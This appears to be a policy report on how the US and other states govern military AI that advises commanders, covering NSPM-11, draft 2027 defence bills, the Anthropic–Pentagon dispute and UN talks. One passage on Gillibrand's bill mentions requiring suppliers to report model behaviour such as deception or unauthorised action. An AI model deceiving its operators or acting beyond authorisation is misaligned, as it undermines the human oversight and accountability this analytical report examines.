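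Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasized rapid adoption. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes its aim of "becoming an ‘AI-first’ warfighting force across all components". The strategy launched Agent Network, a programme for AI agents in planning and targeting, and required officials to write "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, which prevent suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows.

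President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework and its warning about AI-only intelligence. NSPM-11 contains no similar rule, though it orders officials to write new policies and a classified annex that might include one.

### Accountability in the chain of command

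The administration presents NSPM-11 as a way to speed up adoption while keeping commanders answerable. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The memorandum's paragraph on accountability is narrower. It forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect civil liberties and privacy. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. The paragraph doesn't cover targeting mistakes, so an officer who attacked the wrong building abroad on a program's advice would have to answer under the law of armed conflict and military discipline.

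Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess an arrangement that relies on the chain of command rather than external regulators. Its advantage is that a commander knows the mission and can change a bad procedure the same day. But senior commanders also set the pace of operations and decide how much error to accept, as Israeli commanders reportedly did with Lavender. Someone outside the chain of command would be more likely to question those decisions.

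In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

The memorandum's "assurance" requirements are more useful for planning. All AI that national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. For a planning tool, monitoring outcomes would mean recording what it recommended and later checking whether its forecasts were right. A force could use these records to learn where its software fails, which it couldn't learn from having an override button.

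The memorandum also gave officials 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems. The policy must match M-25-21, the White House budget office's 2025 rules for other government systems, "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require testing, training and human oversight when an AI output is a principal basis for certain decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. If officials adopted this criterion in full, it could cover a recommended campaign plan as easily as a target list, but the wording "to the extent appropriate" allows them to adopt much less.

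### The revision of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within the same 90 days, which ended on 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The stated purpose is the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". "AI systems" is a wider term than "weapon systems", so the Pentagon could use the revision to cover decision support, but the memorandum doesn't require this or mention decision support. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the revision or whether any new text covers software that only advises.

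Before the deadline, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official also said the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This claim about the directive repeats the mistake Gregory Allen identified in 2022, because the 2023 directive contains no general human-in-the-loop rule. The official may have described current practice accurately, but commanders could change that practice without anyone amending the directive.

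Democratic senators worried that the revision would weaken human input. Ruben Gallego, who wrote to Hegseth to ask what the Pentagon was considering, said that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Republican Mike Rounds said that new technology could make any policy outdated within six months. This is a reason to review policy regularly and to write rules about what people must be able to do rather than about particular kinds of software. Horowitz, who was less worried about the directive, saw an opportunity for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

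### Which systems the 2026 bills would cover

Members of Congress introduced several competing proposals, and the main ones differ in their criteria for which systems they cover. The table compares how they would treat a tool that drafts options for a military campaign.

| Proposal | What brings a system under it | Does the campaign tool count? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| House section 1513 | The system is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on force | Yes, because the text includes "operational planning" | The defence secretary must update policy within a year |
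| Senate committee bill | The military uses AI to plan an attack | Probably, if its plans include particular attacks | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Gillibrand's bill | The use falls into a "high-consequence" category | Yes if it recommends lethal targets; otherwise largely up to the defence secretary | Senior approval, and an identified decision-maker who can override the system |

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act also mentions courses of action, but only in connection with weapon systems, so it would have little effect on stand-alone planning tools.

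#### House section 1513

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, contains the broadest proposal. Section 1513 covers weapons and, separately, AI used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation" (weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target). The 2023 directive leaves open whether it covers a server program that ranks targets for a whole corps. Section 1513 would cover such a program whether or not it was connected to a launcher.

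The section applies to systems "intended" to influence operational decisions, but it is unclear whose intent counts. If an officer used a general chatbot bought for office work to draft a plan for a river crossing, the rule would cover the chatbot only if the officer's purpose counted, rather than the department's purpose at purchase. Such cases could become common, because section 1512 of the same draft aims to put new AI models on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The phrase "operational decisions" may also exclude advice on whether to start a war, and the section would not bind the White House or the CIA.

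The duties are much less demanding than the scope suggests. The secretary would have to sort systems by factors such as mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences, then set "appropriate" requirements for each category. The new policies would have to cover approval, testing, training, audits and an operator's ability to intervene, but they would not have to require a person to approve anything. The secretary could comply by writing strict rules for target lists and very light ones for campaign plans.

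The policies would have to include procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models or data. The committee's summary describes this as "rapid revalidation", but revalidation means checking that earlier test results still apply, while fielding means giving the new version to its users. The section's wording does not require revalidation before fielding, as a good policy would.

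The proposal's most practical benefit may be its reporting requirement. The secretary would tell the congressional defence committees twice a year, until the end of 2032, which systems and uses the department had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Legislators could then see which planning systems the department had examined, and ask why it had left a major program such as the Maven Smart System unrestricted after the Minab strike.

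The subcommittee also asked for a report on Thunderforge by March 2027, with evidence from every participating command. It wants to know how the program affects the quality and speed of planning, whether it finds strategies that people would miss, whether agents can test new courses of action without manual set-up, and how the Pentagon would expand the program. The subcommittee did not ask how often officers caught bad recommendations or whether the software left out options that would have been safer for civilians, though the Pentagon could interpret "quality" to include both.

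#### The Senate committee bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version on 10 June by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military from planning attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Unlike the House section, this provision would directly limit what the military may do.

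The standard comes from Directive 3000.09, and applying it to planning would extend it well beyond weapons. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what such judgment would involve. An officer who approves 300 targets in an afternoon could claim to have exercised it. The word "attacks" also raises the same question as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which is when a plan becomes a plan for an attack. The rule might therefore not apply to software that allocates aircraft a month before a strike.

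The bill has more detailed provisions on how systems should work. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that systems must let people supervise and stop them, allow a return to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Most of these features suit a drone better than a list of options, but the records would be valuable for both. After a strike like the one at Minab, investigators could use them to see what the software had displayed and which old database entry it had relied on.

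*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes another part of the bill, a provision from Senator Mark Kelly meant to keep authority over lethal force with people. Under the committee's text, the design and use of a system must enable commanders and operators to exercise ultimate responsibility for lethal force. This is better than a rule that only blames the commander afterwards, because responsibility is hard to exercise when a system hides its data sources. But the provision still needs a test that an engineer or inspector can apply.

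The same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. It also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then struggle to test even the weapons, let alone planning software that changes every few weeks.

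#### Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), gives the fullest description of what a human decision-maker needs. It would allow the department to use AI for analysis and recommendations but require an accountable person to exercise judgment in any decision involving force. The department would also have to identify an accountable person or chain of people for each high-consequence application.

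Those people must have training on how the system fails, a record of the commander's intent, and a procedure for passing doubtful outputs to someone else for review. They must also have the "authority and practical ability" to pause or override the system. A captain who may reject any target but has 20 seconds to review each one lacks the practical ability, so on a fair reading, the department would be breaking the rule.

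The bill is weaker on explanation. Decision-makers get the information they need to understand significant recommendations only "to the extent technically feasible". For a large neural network, that might be very little information, and the bill does not require the department to choose a simpler system in that case.

Gillibrand's proposal would require an under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior to approve a high-consequence application in writing before the military could use it in operations. The department would first have to test the application under realistic conditions, carry out a legal review, document known limitations and set up logs for later investigations. Congress would get 15 days' notice or, in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours of first use. Directive 3000.09 requires a similar senior review for some autonomous weapons,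 and the proposal would extend it to software that recommends lethal targets.

The bill's coverage of other kinds of planning is less certain. Its definition of a high-consequence application mentions "military decision support in time-sensitive operations" and critical logistics, but the categories that the secretary must designate include only support for lethal targeting, not decision support in general. The secretary can add categories that carry a serious risk, such as major mission failure. Coverage of a campaign tool that allocates aircraft but never names a target might therefore depend on the secretary's choice, while coverage of a program that ranks launchers would not.

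### Launching nuclear weapons and choosing their targets

The Senate committee and Gillibrand also proposed different limits on AI in nuclear weapons decisions. The committee's text would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's ban would be firmer than the policy Congress adopted for fiscal year 2025, which only states a principle.

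Gillibrand would also ban the use of AI to select nuclear targets. If software chose 40 enemy bases for a nuclear war plan and a president later ordered the plan, the committee's rule would allow it because a person decided to launch, but Gillibrand's ban would not. Her ban comes closer to covering the earlier choices that determine what a president can order in a crisis.

The ban would also be harder to apply. The bill uses a definition of AI from a 2020 law that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Read broadly, this could include fairly old software that matches weapons to targets, and the Pentagon could reasonably object to replacing all of it. It is also unclear whether a planner who picks from a ranked list has used AI "for the selection of targets". A narrower rule could let software calculate the effects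 of an attack but require planners to justify each target without relying on the software's ranking.

The bill also lists nuclear target selection among the uses that need senior approval, even though it bans that use. Neither proposal's ban covers early warning, so a president could still order retaliation because of a false alarm from software. But Gillibrand's definition of high-consequence applications mentions nuclear command, control and communications, so a secretary who designated early warning as high-consequence could at least require tests and approval first.

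### The negotiated defence bill

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version negotiated from the House and Senate texts on 8 December. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress had urged negotiators to include strong limits that protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

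The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps sections on related subjects. One changes the duties of the Defense Innovation Unit, which runs Thunderforge, and another sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. It could not be established whether section 1513, either nuclear ban, or the Senate's rule on planning attacks survived the negotiations, so these provisions should be treated as proposals, not law.

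### Anthropic and the limits a supplier can set

A company that sells AI to the military can also provide some oversight by refusing to allow certain uses. Anthropic tried to do this with its Claude models, which the Maven system reportedly used in the war with Iran. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the company's dispute with the Pentagon to its request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

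Courts have since disagreed about two such designations, which rest on different laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, summarises the rulings. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The cases concern only whether the government may penalise Anthropic in this way and leave open whether the company's limits were wise.

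The Pentagon's case for setting the limits itself is partly democratic, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, while Anthropic's managers are unelected. There is also a practical danger that a supplier will withdraw a model during a battle after a headquarters has built its planning around it. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without people, and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. A supplier may know about failures that its customer has never seen, and contractual limits can apply while Congress is still debating.

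However, Anthropic's two limits would have done little for the oversight of planning. A ban on autonomous weapons does not stop officers from asking Claude to draft a campaign or rank targets, provided a person decides what to do with the answer. Suppliers also may not know how customers use their models. After the Minab strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A company that lacks this knowledge can't enforce a rule about how carefully people review its product's recommendations.

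NSPM-11 moves control further towards the government. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a supplier therefore could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz's article notes that many people see this as a response to the Anthropic dispute.

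The rule against unapproved changes helps oversight. If a supplier quietly replaced the model behind a planning tool, the force's earlier test results might no longer apply, yet officers would go on trusting the tool because of them. But the same rule could delay an urgent correction. A supplier that found its model was confusing hospitals with barracks would need approval to fix it, and headquarters might use the faulty version in the meantime. A better clause would require the government to answer such urgent requests within hours.

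Gillibrand's bill would use suppliers' knowledge without giving them a veto. Companies that provide the most powerful models would have to report thefts, security breaches and corrupted data to the Pentagon within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities within seven days. The seven-day deadline would also cover previously undisclosed behaviour that poses a significant risk, including deception or unauthorised action. The Pentagon would then have another seven days to notify the armed services committees. Seven days is a long time for a staff that approves targets every hour, and the bill does not require the Pentagon to warn the officers using the model.

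## What other states require

Britain's armed forces already had written rules for planning software when Congress debated in 2026 whether to regulate it. Most other governments have published only principles. These are easiest to compare in the United Nations report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which reproduces the views of 31 states, though not those of the United States. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes it as the secretary-general's first report on the subject. The General Assembly had asked about uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, so many governments wrote directly about software that advises commanders.

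| State or body | Does its position cover decision support? | Human role | Who approves a system | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes, including software that develops courses of action | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Depends on the risk, up to ministers | Compulsory in part, as ministry policy rather than statute |
| NATO | Yes, as part of all military AI | Clear human responsibility | Each member decides | No |
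| France | Yes | A leader or operator able to judge the results | Not named; systems need certification | National policy, on top of existing law |
| Netherlands | Yes | "Context-appropriate human judgment and control" | Not named | Political commitment |
| China | Partly: human responsibility for all military AI, human control for weapons | As in the previous column | Not named | No |
| Russia | Unclear: "weapons systems and military equipment" | Responsibility for decisions to use force | Not named | Existing law only |
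| Israel | Probably, as a "high-consequence" application | A responsible human chain of command | Senior officials oversee such applications | Existing law, plus non-binding principles |
| India | Yes, as part of all military AI | "Human judgment and oversight" | Not named | Existing law; evaluation framework still in development in April 2025 |

### Britain's rules for planning software

The British standard of context-appropriate human involvement, under which the person's role varies with the task, began as a rule about weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (June 2022) required it for weapons that "identify, select and attack targets". Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a House of Lords question from that September about how officers would get guidance on what the standard meant in practice.

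The UK Ministry of Defence followed with more detailed instructions in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive known as JSP 936. Its scope includes tools for developing courses of action, allocating tasks and planning logistics. It excludes office tools such as Microsoft Copilot only when the material they produce carries little risk, so the exclusion is very unlikely to cover an officer who uses Copilot to plan an attack across a river.

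British staff must label any document or image that AI helped to produce, so a commander should know when software drafted a plan. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I doesn't require this disclosure. The British rules also require someone to set out, for each agreed use of a system, where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable, and to review this if the use changes.

The rule on machine advice is weaker because JSP 936 words it as a "should", meaning good practice, rather than a "must", meaning compulsory. When AI gives an operator "advice", staff should identify other sources of information and where they came from, so that they understand how much the software influences the decision. This is close to the cross-checking that the ICRC recommends, but a headquarters may decide against it after considering it.

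The ministry also accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a machine learning system reached a particular answer. It relies on testing instead, and says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." That is reasonable for a program that identifies vehicles, because testers can compare its answers with thousands of known ones, but less convincing for campaign plans, because no one can rerun a war to see whether a different plan would have worked better.

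Who must approve a system depends on its ethical risk rating. The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, ministers must approve systems with the two highest ratings, "critical" and "severe". A system rated "major" needs ministry-level approval, for example from the ministry's investment committee. Individual organisations, such as the Army, can approve systems with lower ratings.

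Officials base this rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. If they count an officer's review as a safeguard, they might lower a target-ranking program's rating from severe to moderate, and the Army could then approve it without asking the ministry. A sounder method would first measure how many planted errors such officers catch in exercises.

In the UK, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the Ministry of Defence an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. These officers issued the ministry's report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Compliance may still take years. A cover note describes the directive that sets these requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that can't meet a requirement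 may assess the risk and plan how to comply later.

### NATO, France and the Netherlands

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the alliance's standard as "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same wording as in the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Lithuania describes the NATO principles as not legally binding in its submission to the United Nations.

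Members have added to these principles. Spain's strategy includes privacy and calls for ways to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Norway's submission is more relevant to planning. Norway argues that safeguards for human control matter more the closer an application is to combat, and gives decision support as its example. On that view, a program that ranks launchers needs tighter control than one that orders spare parts, even though neither is a weapon. Norway also wants armed forces to specify clearly who has authority to decide on a system's use.

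France told the United Nations that its forces use records of incidents involving ammunition and explosives to build tools that predict threats in particular areas. A French operator or military leader must be able to use personal judgment to check whether the results comply with orders and the law. Being able to check implies having enough time and information to disagree. But France also wants to define appropriate human control "without restricting the capabilities" of the system. If speed is one of those capabilities, the two aims conflict whenever an officer stops to check the results.

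France has a standing Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the government but has no power to approve or ban a system. Its 2021 opinion on autonomy dealt with weapons, rejecting fully autonomous lethal ones but accepting some autonomy under human command. In its submission, France asks for systems to be evaluated and certified according to how critical their functions are. This could include planning software, but France doesn't name the official who would refuse a certificate.

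The Dutch government discusses decision support more directly than most states do. It expects decision-support systems to help commanders formulate courses of action, and warns that the systems might propose unlawful ones. It also argues that more human control does not necessarily make AI more responsible. It wants to decide case by case how much control is needed.

The Dutch are right that adding people doesn't always help. However, a case-by-case approach with no minimum lets a rushed force decide that each case needs very little oversight.

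### China and Russia

China has told the United Nations that human beings must always be "the ultimate subject of responsibility" for military AI in general, but it calls for human control only of "relevant weapons systems." Its submission does not mention decision support, though it proposes testing and a tiered management system, which could place planning software in a high tier. It also asks the major powers not to seek absolute military superiority through AI.

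Chinese military writing focuses more on command. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 led Chinese officers to discuss how software might help commanders, and some expected combat to become too fast for human decisions. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2024 researchers at a Chinese military college reportedly described an "AI commander" that took the top role in simulated wars but was confined to a laboratory.

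This does not prove that China has violated its stated policy, because the evidence comes from a laboratory experiment rather than an operational headquarters. Even a real planning system might not conflict with that policy, since people could keep control of every weapon while following a campaign plan written by software.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions on military AI and rejects "meaningful human control" as a term with no legal standing. It accepts that people are always responsible for decisions to use force. Under its proposal, responsibility for using an AI-based system falls on the official who assigns the task and gives the order, and that official should know how the system works. The proposal is clearer than many Western statements about who is responsible for a mistake.

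Russia takes a much looser view of control. It wants each state to choose its own methods and says direct control "need not be the only option". It would allow either a human operator or "an upper-level control system" to intervene. Read literally, this would let one machine supervise another. Russia also lists using AI to process information for military decisions as one way to reduce risk, whereas Norway and Switzerland treat decision support as a source of risk.

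Russia says in its submission that its forces strictly follow the law of armed conflict. Ukraine, in its submission to the same report, accuses Russia of systematically violating that law during the invasion. The dispute goes well beyond AI, but it shows that a government's general promise to follow the law can establish little about its use of a particular system.

### Israel and India

Israel's submission to the United Nations draws on the American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Israel has endorsed. It lists legal reviews, appropriate care by staff, and oversight by senior officials of "high-consequence applications". These are not limited to weapons, so a program that recommends people as targets should qualify. The submission does not name any Israeli system or explain how officers check its output.

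The Israeli military was more specific in April 2024, when it told journalists that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Blanchard and Bruun cite another official statement, from June 2024, on the use of data technologies in intelligence work. Reports of 20-second approvals are hard to reconcile with this account. If the reports are right, operators may have broken Israel's own rule as well as the stricter standards its critics propose. Whether Lavender counts as a database or an AI system matters less than whether the analysts had other evidence and time to use it.

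India considers human judgment and oversight essential to all military use of AI. It was developing a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, based on five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Human oversight is not one of them, so a planning tool could do well on all five even if it gave officers no time to reject its recommendations, unless evaluators add a separate test. India told the UN that any regulation should focus on uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This would suit decision support, because the same language model can summarise a supply report or recommend an air strike.

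### Why European AI law leaves out armed forces

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for AI in military operations.

The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who made it. If a company sells the same route-planning program to an army and a civilian ambulance service, only the army's use is exempt. If the army later lends its version to the police for civilian work, the Act can also apply to that use.

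The Act requires high-risk civilian systems to allow effective human oversight, and it specifically mentions automation bias in systems that provide information or recommendations. This rule fits military planning unusually well, but the exemption excludes military systems from it. The rule can cover a program that recommends which job applicants to interview, but not one that recommends which buildings to bomb. Austria's submission to the United Nations suggests that the Act's method of matching duties to risk might still be useful for military AI. Armed forces could adopt it voluntarily.

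The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 members, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence", as the organisation's founding statute has done since 1949. Governments also don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's forecast of a neighbour's intentions might come under the national security provision, while the army's plan for responding to an attack would fall outside the convention.

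Because of these exemptions, the two main European agreements on AI give no outside regulator the power to inspect a military planning system. States still have their duties under the law of armed conflict and human rights treaties.

### Existing law, voluntary principles or new rules

Russia argues most plainly that existing law is enough. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) reports little opposition to applying that law to military AI. Iran, an exception, told the United Nations that it was "premature to assert the full applicability" of international law to AI.

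Existing law already binds armed forces, but Switzerland points out a problem with relying on it alone. Developers could build a permissive reading of the law into software, for example by defining lawful targets very broadly. That reading could then affect every recommendation an army receives, rather than only the cases one lawyer handles. Officers might follow the system's rules perfectly and still cause far more civilian harm than the law is meant to allow.

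Britain, France, the Netherlands, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea favour voluntary principles alongside existing law. South Korea thinks binding rules would be premature while states still disagree about what responsible military AI is. Lithuania warns against restrictions that hold back careful states when others refuse them. These are better arguments against a detailed treaty than against national rules. A British requirement to label AI-written plans, for example, takes little effort and doesn't depend on Russia doing the same.

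Critics of the voluntary approach object to the word "responsible". Iran considers it too abstract to regulate anything and would replace it with "peaceful", which is hardly more precise in a military context. Mexico makes the stronger objection that the word could imply approval of autonomous weapons before states have agreed on legal limits. Indonesia makes a similar complaint about "meaningful human control" and asks states to agree on what the term requires in practice. It also wants UN discussions to include war planning.

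Iran and Serbia want binding rules for military AI in general. El Salvador would start with standards of responsible behaviour and work towards binding rules. China and India support some international regulation but do not ask for a treaty on decision support. Egypt wants a legal ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. For other military AI, it would prioritise target selection and command and control over logistics planning and intelligence gathering.

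Pakistan gives one of the clearest warnings about AI advice. It fears that commanders will trust flawed recommendations over their own caution, and later blame the software. But it calls for binding measures mainly on autonomous weapons and nuclear risks, and proposes guidelines for military AI more broadly, including systems that advise commanders.

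## International talks on military AI beyond weapons

Governments mostly discuss autonomous weapons separately from software that advises commanders, a division Pakistan also makes in its proposals. Only the weapons talks have a mandate to draft an international instrument. The software comes up in several other forums, where states share experience and make voluntary promises. Blanchard and Bruun surveyed these processes in June 2025 and found no multilateral forum dedicated to regulating decision support.

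### Why decision support fell between forums

States set up the Geneva expert group in 2016, when diplomats worried mainly that armed drones would start to kill without human involvement. Christof Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which did much to start the debate, concentrated on robotics and seldom mentioned AI. Blanchard and Bruun explain that the group has since stayed mostly neutral about technology, looking at what a weapon does regardless of the software it runs. Under this approach, a landmine can count as an autonomous weapon although it contains no AI, while a language model that drafts an entire campaign does not count as one.

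Diplomats turned to decision support later than to weapons, prompted by reports from Gaza and Ukraine and a wider public debate about AI. The rules that came out of that debate, such as the EU's AI Act, largely exempt armed forces, so they don't cover military planning software. Rules on weapons don't cover it either, because it isn't a weapon.

| Process | Does it cover decision support? | Main result by early December 2026 | Binding? |
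|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Not if the software only recommends | A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Undecided |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | A UN report and three days of talks | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | A list of promises about national practice | No |
| REAIM summits | Yes | Three outcome documents | No |
| UNIDIR forum | Yes, as part of military AI | Voluntary guidelines for companies, still in preparation | No |
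| US and China talks | Yes, by the American account | A spoken agreement on human involvement | No |

### The Geneva review conference

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop an agreement. Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules for machines that can kill without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. States did not commit to binding rules, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

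*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording of the text under negotiation grew weaker. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A draft from about two o'clock on Saturday morning still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The final text leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

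Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and blames the United States as well as Russia for the weak result. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also blame both countries. But nearly all the specific objections in Løvold's account of the last night came from Russia, so it is hard to tell how much the American delegation contributed.

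A stronger mandate would have had little effect on planning software, because the group's working definition excludes systems that only recommend. Some campaigners use a broader definition. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted "AI in the targeting cycle" as autonomous weapons technology when criticising the outcome. The content of the future instrument is still unsettled, so a state could propose a paragraph on software that recommends targets, but any other state could block it.

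### The General Assembly's resolutions

In 2024 the Netherlands, South Korea and 20 other countries sponsored General Assembly resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. The United Nations record of the draft lists the United States among the sponsors. The resolution led to the secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI. Like all such resolutions, it is a non-binding recommendation.

Its most useful feature for planning software is that it covers a system's whole life, from before design, through testing and use, to sale and decommissioning. Rules about weapons tend to concentrate on the moment of attack, but people choose a planning program's data, permitted actions and default weights long before then.

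The 2025 version (80/58) arranged for states to discuss the report in person. The United States, previously the resolution's most powerful sponsor, voted against this version, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation saw the text as a step down the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

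The first UN gathering on the subject took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments, but the United States did not attend. The agenda, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), explicitly listed decision-support systems as one topic in a 90-minute session, alongside the use of force, accountability and the role of human operators. The organisers asked delegates what "supervision, override mechanisms, or decision-validation processes" are needed, especially for decisions with strategic implications, a question that applies to a cabinet considering war as well as to an officer approving a target.

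Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many delegates feared faster decisions would leave less time for informed judgment. According to NDTV, India's ambassador said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". Delegates did not agree on what to do, and their proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to simple exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding.

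One proposal was a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Its effect would depend on what counts as a decision. If it covered only the final approval of a strike, almost every government could sign it without changing anything, since officials already say that a person makes that choice. If it also covered the steps before approval, a state that signed could no longer use the Maven Smart System to suggest targets, and few armed forces that own such software would accept that.

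Most participants thought further talks would be useful. The South Korean government's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), published in early November, reports that the UN has adopted the resolution again. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, normally votes at that time of year, and the full Assembly votes in December. The announcement lists "structured dialogue" among its topics, which suggests the sponsors want something more regular than a single meeting.

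### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States had earlier promoted its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final version in November 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though China, Russia and India have not.

The declaration's definition of AI includes decision support. It covers machines that perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as making predictions and "generating recommendations". These tasks can be "purely in the digital realm", so a program doesn't have to be connected to a weapon. The definition therefore covers a tool that drafts campaign plans, although the Pentagon's weapons directive does not.

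Endorsing states say that armed forces should use AI in operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Senior officials should oversee high-consequence applications, including those that are not weapons. People who use or approve a system should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

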